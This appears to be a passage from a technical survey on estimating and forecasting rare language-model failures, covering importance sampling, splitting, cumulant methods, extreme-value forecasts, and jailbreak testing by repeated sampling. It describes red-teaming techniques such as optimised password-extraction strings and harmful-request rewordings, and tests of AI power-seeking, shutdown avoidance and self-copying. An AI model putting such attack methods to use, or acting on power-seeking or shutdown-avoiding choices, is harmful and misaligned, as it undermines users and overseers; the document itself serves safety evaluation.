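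Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark without adjusting the estimates. They corrected an error in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

| Method | Layers | Equal costs (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1 | 225 | 83,800 |
| | 2 | 443 | 338,000 |
| | 4 | 707 | 538,000 |
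| MHIS | 1 | 456 | 312,000 |
| | 2 | 453 | 285,000 |
| | 4 | 380 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 1 | 67 | 8 |
| | 2 | 54 | 2,017 |
| | 4 | 47 | 857 |
| Splitting | 1 | 17 | 670 |
| | 2 | 51 | 20,500 |
| | 4 | 28 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling fell from first place to last because it often returned zero for the rarest targets, and the adjustment no longer hid this. Its high ranking in the earlier study therefore depended partly on information that evaluators would not normally have.

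Which of the other two methods did better depends on α. Splitting did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, though the difference was negligible on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised more, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. A regulator worried about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer QLD, while a developer who has to investigate every alarm might prefer splitting.

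A few targets could account for much of this reversal. With an α of 2, an estimate close to zero for a target of probability 10^-7 has a loss of about 300,000. That one error adds about 1,200 to the average over 256 targets. A cautious evaluator could also multiply the splitting estimates by a safety factor instead of relying on QLD's tendency to overestimate.

None of the methods was accurate without adjustment. Splitting's average loss on the one-layer model was 17, equivalent to being wrong by a factor of about 110 every time. Rerunning a method would not reveal such errors, because repeated runs gave nearly the same answer for a given target. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in error.

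Parulekar and Liu trace many of splitting's worst underestimates to the distribution it assumes for activations. They usually use one with heavier tails than the normal distribution. In a test on 12 hexadecimal targets, 8% of the estimates with this setting were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% with a normal distribution. An evaluator would have to choose the shape of the tail without having seen any activations that far out. The extreme activations the method reaches may also not correspond to any possible text.

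Liu, Didier and colleagues do not assume a distribution of activations in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They sample only from the original model, and repeatedly shift their sampling towards partial outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event.

The comparison also relies partly on targets whose probabilities are poorly measured. A target with probability 10^-9 appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability is uncertain by about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD under equal costs, although it still did better on the rarer of the remaining targets.

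Splitting also took roughly 40 times as many arithmetic operations per target as MHIS on the two-layer model. Its computing for all 256 targets equalled about 2 billion ordinary runs of the model, nearly half the number used to find the true probabilities. Naive sampling can count every target in the same runs, so splitting saved little computing on this benchmark as a whole. It could save far more for a single event much rarer than 10^-9, since each further factor of ten in rarity adds only two or three levels, but nobody could check the result by brute force.

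### Estimating without running the model

Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the Alignment Research Center's team moved from language models to simpler networks, where they could prove results. The main outcome so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026). Gabriel Wu, who wrote the 2024 paper with Hilton, is a different person.

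A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is one of the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The width n is the length of the list. Wu and colleagues choose the weights at random, draw inputs from a normal distribution, and estimate that particular network's average output.

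Wu and colleagues calculate how each layer changes the distribution of the numbers passing through it, instead of running the network on sampled inputs. They describe these distributions by their cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable X is its mean μ and the second is its variance σ². The third, the average of (X − μ)³, measures how lopsided the distribution is. The fourth, the average of (X − μ)⁴ minus 3σ⁴, measures how heavy its tails are. Groups of variables also have joint cumulants, the simplest of which is the covariance.

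All cumulants above the second are zero for a normal distribution, so the first few give a good description of any distribution that is nearly normal. The calculation then proceeds through the network as follows:

1. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants by an exact formula. The mean of a weighted sum, for example, is the weighted sum of the means.
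3. Applying ReLU makes the distribution lopsided. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 becomes one with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The method computes such means and variances directly, and approximates the remaining cumulants with a series of polynomials.
4. The next layer adds up n of these outputs. A sum of many weakly related numbers is close to normal, so the higher cumulants shrink again and the calculation can repeat.

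The approximation comes from ignoring cumulants above some order K. In a wide network the ignored terms are small, and the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. Achieving this rate required careful treatment of cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, because those do not shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues left out that treatment, the error stopped falling as the networks grew wider.

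The method is provably faster than naive sampling by a factor of the network's width, n. To reach a mean squared error of ε², naive sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. The fastest method needs about n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in place of ReLU, and a required mean squared error no larger than about 1/n². It also ignores constant factors, so the speedup at width 256 may not be 256-fold.

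In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the method beat naive sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000 times. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than naive sampling because its error, unlike that of sampling, grows with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method was often slower than sampling, which the researchers attribute to unoptimised code.

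The test for rare events replaced the last function with one that equals 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 naive samples. At probabilities near one in 570,000, its relative error was below 30%. Naive sampling would need about 6 million samples for the same accuracy, roughly 1,100 times as many. With only 5,695 samples, naive sampling's error would be about ten times the true probability, which is worse than always answering zero. The new method remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly one in 50 million, below which no method was much better than answering zero.

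Much of the gain came from using the third cumulant. When Wu and colleagues estimated only the mean and variance and assumed a normal tail, as the simplest method in the 2024 study did, their results were considerably less accurate.

### From random networks to trained ones

Nearly all the networks in the paper and its appendices have random weights. The appendices vary the width, depth and activation function, but include only one experiment with training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They calculated the imitation error from cumulants, rather than measuring it on sampled inputs, and used gradient descent to reduce it. The smaller network learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used similar compute per step.

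Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shortfall. Their accuracy guarantees cover random weights, and training makes the weights less random. The calculated error is also wrong in a consistent direction, whereas the random errors of ordinary sampling tend to cancel out over many steps. The experiment shows that a developer can train a network against such an estimate, but it did not involve a rare failure. They also cite earlier researchers who trained small image classifiers with a simpler version of the method that stops at the second cumulant.

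A trained network is harder to analyse than a random one because learning can give particular higher cumulants a large effect on the output. A failure that depends on a specific combination of ten tokens might leave the mean and variance of every neuron almost unchanged. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the estimator extra information about which cumulants to track, and updating that information after every training step. It compares the random network to the base case of a proof by induction, and the update to the much harder inductive step.

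The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a calculation based on a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of that structure. *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained networks with two layers. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) sets out a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using an estimator meant to stay accurate under adversarial pressure. If the plan succeeds, a developer could train against the estimate with less risk of lowering it without making catastrophes rarer.

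Another obstacle is that the calculation starts from a normal distribution, whose cumulants are known exactly, but developers know the distribution of real prompts only through examples. Wu and colleagues list handling this kind of distribution among the main problems still to solve.

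## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small test, from 2025

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries, sees no failures, and expects 100,000 queries after release. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 300 failures after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, showed how to get more information from such a test by measuring each query's probability of producing a failure. This distinguishes a query that fails once in 10,000 answers from one that fails once in a billion, even if neither fails in the test. If the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, the developer can extrapolate them to the number of queries expected after release.

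Low probability estimation gives an estimated probability for one particular rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that forecasting is better suited to predicting when failures will start to appear as use grows.

### Three risks

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries with per-query failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

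- The worst-query risk is the highest of the n probabilities. It matters most when somebody who finds a query that works can use it again and again.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. It counts only queries that cause the failure routinely.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ). It matters most when a single failure would be a catastrophe.

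The aggregate risk can be high even if the other two are low, because many small probabilities add up. All three depend heavily on the riskiest queries, and a small test will not include most of them.

### Extending a line beyond the test

The method has five steps, in which log means the natural logarithm:

1. Measure the failure probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
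3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds, and use this as the forecast for the worst of n queries.

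At Q(n), the share S is 1/n, so the line gives

−log n = a Q(n) + b,

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Converting Q(n) back to a probability gives a forecast of exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The paper prints the formula for Q(n) with the opposite sign on b, but that sign does not follow from the line before the formula.

The double logarithm in step 2 keeps the forecast probabilities between 0 and 1. A straight line fitted to probabilities or their logarithms would eventually give a probability above 1, whereas any value of the score ψ converts back to a probability in that range.

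Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest failure probability is 1 in 10,000, the tenth-highest is 1 in a million, and the other eight lie on the line between them. One answer to each query would almost certainly show no failure. The two scores are −2.22 and −2.63, and the logarithms of the two shares are −6.91 and −4.61, so a is −5.68 and b is −19.52. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51 and

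Q = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41,

which converts to a probability of 1.7%. With the sign as printed, the answer would be 99.6%.

| Queries in use | Failure probability of the worst query | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 73% |

The last column counts only the riskiest 1% of queries, takes their probabilities from the line, and averages over the queries a deployment might receive. It is much higher than the middle column because lesser risks add up and because some deployments will include an unusually risky query. The same line gives the behaviour frequency. About one query in 51,000 would have a failure probability above 1%, and one in 2.4 billion above 50%.

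Extending the line to 100,000 queries gives an average of about 0.13 failures, whereas the rule of three could only rule out more than 300. The forecast is much more specific because it assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test.

### What extreme value theory supplies

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Its main theorem resembles the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. If the highest of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Distributions with very heavy tails lead to the Fréchet family, many with a finite upper limit lead to the reverse Weibull, and a wide range of others, including the normal and exponential,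 lead to the Gumbel.

A Gumbel variable exceeds x with probability

1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

where μ sets its location and β its spread. When x is large, this is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is −(x−μ)/β. That is a straight line in x, with slope −1/β. If the maxima of a set of scores tend towards a Gumbel distribution, the upper tail of the scores themselves is approximately straight in the same way.

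Jones and colleagues use an analogy to support treating a model's scores as members of the Gumbel family, which the theorem does not establish. In training, a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the computing used. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the worst query might fall as a power of n. In the worked example, it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries.

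The theorem also does not give the test size at which the line becomes straight. The normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, but its tail still bends at any finite distance. Experiments must therefore determine whether ten scores from a small test are far enough into the tail.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries on each to draw out harmful information. They removed queries that already contained the key fact. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

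The researchers chose one harmful sentence per topic and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This takes a single run, instead of millions of sampled answers per query. In some tests they supplied the beginning of the sentence and measured the probability of its key word. Both measures miss harmful answers that are worded differently.

They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution. This amounts to fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table converts the average errors into the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong. Its last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned choices.

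| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, key word | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of any failure, harmful sentence | 19 | 330 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts above 50%, misaligned choice | 11 | 12,500 |

For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the truth. Given the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were so small that even such errors made little absolute difference, but a developer with one forecast would not know whether it was among the bad ones. Larger tests reduced the line's typical error from a factor of about 105 with 100 queries to 22 with 1,000, but hardly improved the log-normal forecasts.

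The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The log-normal's errors were largest for the share of queries above a threshold, where moderately underestimating how high the tail reaches leads to greatly underestimating how many queries cross a high threshold.

When Jones and colleagues averaged the line's threshold forecasts over many random tests, the error on a log scale halved. Much of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be in a test, and a developer normally has only one test. The method gives no margin of error to account for this.

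A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts for the worst query were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. When no test query reached a 50% chance of producing the key word but one in the simulated deployment did, the forecast exceeded 50% three times in four. These deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and the failures were common enough to measure by sampling. The method would be more practical if each probability took less computation to estimate. Angell and colleagues have used their lower-compute estimates to forecast the worst of a set of unseen queries.

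### Misaligned choices and red-teaming

Ordinary users can also trigger failures without trying to. A company that builds a product on a language model writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that might make the model a sales assistant or a medical adviser. Some of these prompts could make misaligned behaviour more likely. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts and put 107 multiple-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions tested whether the model would seek power (41 questions), avoid shutdown (33), or copy itself or important information elsewhere (33). In one question, a government agency asked for help, and the model could either analyse data on existing policies or create new ones. Creating new policies counted as power-seeking.

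The typical error for the worst system prompt was about 14%, but it rose to a factor of 1.5 when no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. Forecasts from the line were too low in 24% of cases, and those from the log-normal were too low in about 90%. When the researchers combined several questions into one score, the two methods performed about equally well. A choice between two written options also may not predict what a model would do with real tools.

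The forecasts also helped to allocate effort in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail. For example, a red team might have to choose between generating attacks with Claude 3.5 Haiku and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose attacks tend to be better but cost 10 to 100 times as much. After 100 to 1,000 trial queries from each, the team can extend both lines to the number of queries it can afford from each model and choose the one with the higher forecast.

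In 223 such comparisons, the forecast picked the better model 63% of the time. Always picking whichever model was more often better would have been right 54% of the time. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. In one example, the forecast correctly favoured generating ten times as many attacks with Haiku, even though Sonnet's attacks were better and improved faster with more queries.

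The researchers checked their forecasts against simulated deployments, which were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests and therefore small enough to test directly. The line can be extended to billions of queries with no extra work, but nobody has checked a forecast at that scale. Such a forecast also assumes that queries in use resemble those in the test, so it can become invalid if the conditions of use change.

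### Why the line is usually too high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the forecasting error into parts caused by random noise, the bend of the tail, and rare kinds of query that the test missed.

The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and it usually raises the forecast. The highest of 1,000 random scores is, averaged on a log scale, about a 1-in-1,780 score, and the tenth-highest is about a 1-in-105 score. The method treats them as 1-in-1,001 and 1-in-100 scores. It therefore spreads the rise between them over a tenfold increase in rarity, when the average increase is seventeenfold. This makes the line too steep, and the error grows as the line extends. The bias is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that about two-thirds of their forecasts of the worst query were too high.

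Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the size of the forecast's bias for ten scores from a test of 44 queries and a deployment of 891. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast matches the worst score expected from a deployment 2.7 times as large. They also derived corrections that remove the bias exactly but leave most of the random variation.

The forecast will be too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line further out, as they must when there is a ceiling on how risky a query can be, and too low if they rise faster. A developer therefore can't treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin, because a faster rise can cancel or reverse it.

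### The missed mode

The most dangerous error occurs when a rare kind of query, or mode, is much riskier than the rest and the test happens to contain none of it. Suppose a mode makes up 1 in 5,000 queries. A random test of 1,000 queries misses it with probability

(1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82.

A deployment of 100,000 queries will include about 20 from this mode, and the chance that it includes none is about one in 500 million. In 82% of tests, the developer fits a line to only the common queries, although the worst queries in deployment will come from this mode.

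In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 queries was a 1.7% failure probability for the worst query and a 12% chance of at least one failure. If each query in the missed mode fails half the time, the worst query's failure probability is at least 50%, and the deployment should produce about ten failures. The forecast could be this wrong even if the ten highest scores lay exactly on a straight line.

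The next table shows how the danger depends on how common the mode is.

| Frequency of the mode | Expected number in 100,000 queries | Chance that 1,000 test queries include none | Chance that the test includes none and the deployment some |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 200 | 14% | 14% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 20 | 82% | 82% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 2 | 98% | 85% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 | 99.8% | 18% |

The problem is therefore worst for failure modes too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. A developer who expects a billion queries would face it with far rarer modes too.

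A better formula for extending the line would not help, because two models that differ only on the missed mode would produce the same test results, and no method that uses only those results could distinguish them. A larger test would help, but by the rule of three the developer would need 15,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one from a mode that makes up 1 in 5,000. One such query among the ten highest scores would make the line unreliable, since the other nine would still come from common queries. Getting about ten queries from the mode, enough to fill the top ten, would take a test of 50,000 queries, half the size of the deployment.

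### Tails in real conversations

A language model wrote the queries in Jones and colleagues' experiments from a few standard instructions, so they may have been more alike than real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

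In one case, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050, even though it extrapolated to a set only about eight times as large. Schwarzer and Niekum picked this case for its large error, but eight of the 40 sets of prompts had larger underestimates.

Other measurements on the same collection had differently shaped tails. With tests of 5,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 50,000, the average forecast was too high for the answer's length, its toxicity as rated by a classifier, and the average unpredictability of its words. It was too low for the answer's total unpredictability. The forecasts for all eleven models had underestimated the probability of an offensive first word, but here, with a larger test and a somewhat different set of prompts, the average forecast of that probability was too high. Success on one kind of failure is therefore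 weak evidence that the forecast will work on another, or even on the same failure with a test of a different size.

### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum responded by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At each training step, they split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fitted the line to the test set, measured its squared error on the highest deployment scores, and adjusted the model's parameters to reduce that error.

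A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one early run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore blocked any part of an update that worked by raising an input's risk score. It also penalised changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

The first test used a password game with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. The model's instructions included a secret password and an order never to reveal it, and each prompt was an attempt to extract the password. About 0.3% of the prompts ended in text that a search program had optimised to make the model fail. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the game reproduced the missed-mode problem.

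The second experiment used an agent that had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A test set had 96 layouts, and a deployment had 1,920. In the table, direct safety training means training only to lower the risk scores or, for the grid agent, to raise the return. Calibration adjusts the forecast using a formula fitted to past errors.

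| Reduction in squared forecast error | Password game | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | under 6 times | 6 times |
| Direct safety training | under 6 times | 15 times |
| Direct safety training and calibration | under 6 times | 26 times |
| Training for predictability | about 60 times | 14 times |
| Training for predictability and calibration | about 75 times | 52 times |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error means the typical error shrank about eightfold. In the password game, training for predictability and direct safety training each lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. For the agent, training for predictability cut the worst shortfall from the best possible return by a factor of 3.5 and raised the average return by 27%, compared with a factor of 2.6 and 18% under direct training.

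The password result is less useful than the 60-fold figure suggests, because when the highest failure probability is around 10^-40, a forecast error of several orders of magnitude makes no practical difference. The model was far safer, but no safer than direct safety training had made it.

A gentler version of the method, which limits how far the risk scores can move, is a better test of predictability itself. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, roughly halving the typical error. In the password game, the highest failure probability fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude, and the model's ordinary behaviour changed little. On WildChat, the forecast improved for 33 of the 40 held-out sets of prompts. The main method had made the models' replies collapse in the first runs on the WildChat prompts.

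The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a 4-billion-parameter version by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

The training reduces the missed-mode problem only for modes that the developer already has examples of. The password model was trained on prompts with optimised strings, and the grid agent was trained on layouts with many traps. The test set could leave out these cases because the large training set included them. A mode missing from both sets would not directly influence training, and the developer would have no evidence that the forecast covered it.

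## Estimating rare harmful answers to a fixed prompt, in 2026

Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues require a failure probability for each test query, and measuring it by naive sampling takes a lot of compute. In 2026 several groups published faster ways to estimate the chance that a model gives any harmful answer to a fixed prompt.

### Why one answer per prompt misleads

Many safety tests put each harmful request to a model once. Angell and colleagues tested five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with 313 such requests. The table compares each model's greedy answer, made by choosing the most likely token at every step, with 10,000 sampled answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

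| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering a prompt harmfully, a test that samples one answer will miss the problem 99.9% of the time, but a sample of 10,000 answers will almost certainly include a harmful one. Some of the additional failures flagged may be the judge's false alarms, which also accumulate as more answers are sampled.

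Whether Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B is safer also depends on how many times people will ask. The two models tied on greedy answers. With a moderate number of samples, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer, but beyond about 1,000 answers per request it had failed on more requests than Qwen2.5-7B. The reason seems to be that Qwen2.5-7B has more requests with a fairly high failure probability, while Llama-3.1-8B has more with a very low but nonzero probability.

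The right-hand column of the table rises with the number of answers per request, so it is not a failure probability. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes this point about its own test of 100 answers to each of 50 requests, in which a request with one harmful answer counts the same as a request with 90. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), which used the same 313 requests on Qwen2.5-7B, going from 5 answers per request to 25 raised the number of requests with at least one failure from 36 to 57, while the share of answers that failed rose only from 5.9% to 6.2%.

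The number of answers an evaluator needs depends on what they want to know. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one answer from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. Three answers are reasonable for learning what a model usually does, but under a majority verdict a request counts as safe even if nine of its 20 answers are harmful. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that tests with three or fewer answers substantially underestimate the risk. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports that estimates settle after 20 to 50 answers. However, an estimate can settle at zero even when the model sometimes fails. By the rule of three, the failure probability could still be up to about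 6% after 50 answers without a failure.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they need to sample. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each harmful answer x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original model's probability of giving it and q(x) is the copy's.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight p(x)/q(x) is a product of one factor per token, and small differences between the two models compound. If the original model's probability is 1% higher than the copy's at each of 300 tokens, the weight is about 20. If it is 2% higher, the weight is about 380. A few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate.

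Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. They can mix the copy's probabilities with the original's at each token. If the original supplies a share α of the mixture, no token's factor can exceed 1/α. They can also switch back to the original model after the first part of the answer, which makes every later factor 1. With equal mixing and a switch after ten tokens, for example, no weight could exceed 2^10, or 1,024.

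Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows why this matters. The variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here k is the number of answers, r is the chance that the sampler gives a harmful one, and D measures how unevenly the weights are spread among the harmful answers. Suppose the failure probability is 1 in 10,000 and the sampler gives a harmful answer half the time. If all the harmful answers have equal weights, D is 0 and 100 answers give a relative standard error of 10%. The same precision would take about 10,000 answers if D were 50, and a million with naive sampling.

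Altering the copy more strongly raises r but usually raises D as well. Angell and colleagues therefore tried random combinations of settings on a tenth of the requests and estimated which one came closest to the ideal sampler, which would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model. They then used that combination for all the requests. On every model, the chosen combination had the lowest error of those they compared.

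Estimates from 500 to 1,000 weighted answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 naive answers, which is 10 to 20 times as many. In another comparison, 500 weighted answers showed a nonzero risk on more requests than 1,000 naive answers did.

The reference figures are rough for the rarest failures. If the probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 naive answers has a 37% chance of containing none, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers from the comparison. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The agreement is therefore good evidence for probabilities around 1 in 1,000 and weaker evidence at 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates, which go down to 5 × 10^-12, are too small to check by naive sampling.

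The method also needs examples of the failure, and Yang and colleagues point out that collecting them may itself be a rare-event problem. As with any importance sampling, the estimate can miss kinds of harmful answer that the altered copy hardly ever gives.

### Ordinary questions and reworded requests

The same approach works for failures that nobody is trying to cause. Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts). Each test had 20 leading questions, including one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer of the two failures. The researchers chose questions that made failures common enough to check, so the results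 do not show how often these failures occur in ordinary conversations.

The probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a request may be a poor predictor of the probability for another. Grok-3, a language model from xAI, produced 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and many changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Choosing at random among the original and its 25 rewordings would give at least a 1% chance of a harmful answer.

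Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference, so Angell and colleagues checked it with naive sampling, drawing 100 answers to each of 100 requests.

| Model | Original wording: requests with a harmful answer | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A few rewordings changed the meaning of the request. In one, the user asked how to proceed legally and no longer admitted wanting to trick a shop. But most stayed close to the original, and the increases are too large for a few loose paraphrases to explain.

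Because single wordings are so unreliable, Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from many requests together. Let F(τ) be the share of test requests whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n.

Forecasts based on a test set of 30% of the 7,725 rewordings worked well for the other 70% at several thresholds.

This was an easy forecast. The random split almost certainly put versions of every request in both sets, so the test included no kind of request that the forecast had missed. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request fell in the larger set is about 1 in 7,500. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest estimate in the test set, whereas Jones and colleagues used extreme value theory to extrapolate further.

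### Tilting whole answers

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a method from statistical physics that leaves the model unchanged and needs a score for each complete answer. They tested it by estimating how often TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, writes something very hard to read. Each answer was a 100-token continuation of the same story opening, scored with a standard readability index based on word and sentence length.

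They sample from a tilted distribution,

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(b × score(x)),

in which a larger b makes high-scoring answers commoner. Wu and Hilton used the same form for inputs. To sample answers from it, Dorman and colleagues repeat three steps many times:

1. Cut the current answer at a random point.
2. Have the model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new answer if it scores higher. If it scores lower, keep it with probability exp(b × the change in score), and otherwise go back to the old one.

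The model produces each ending as often as it normally would, so its token probabilities cancel out in the third step. An evaluator therefore needs only the text of the answers and a way to have the model continue a partial answer.

Dorman and colleagues raised the tilt in ten stages in each direction, with 40,000 steps per stage. They combined the samples from all the stages with some untilted samples to reconstruct the original distribution, solving for the unknown normalising constants of all the tilts together. This method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million naive answers could, using a similar number of tokens. The distributions were far from normal, so fitting a normal curve to typical answers would have misjudged the tails.

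The estimates in the far tail are rough. Each new answer shares its beginning with the last, so the starting answer can influence a run for a long time, and stopping too soon biases the estimate. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the runs, some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size. They think the results are probably right to within an order of magnitude. Longer runs reduce both the bias and the random error, while more runs of the same length reduce only the random error.

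Sampling the tail also produces examples of the failures. Many of the least readable stories were repetitive, and one invented a character's name and then repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. This was unlike human writing or the training stories, yet the model gave these repetitive texts a high probability compared with other answers of the same length. They are rare as a group because ordinary stories vastly outnumber them. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model starts repeating itself when its output no longer resembles its training data.

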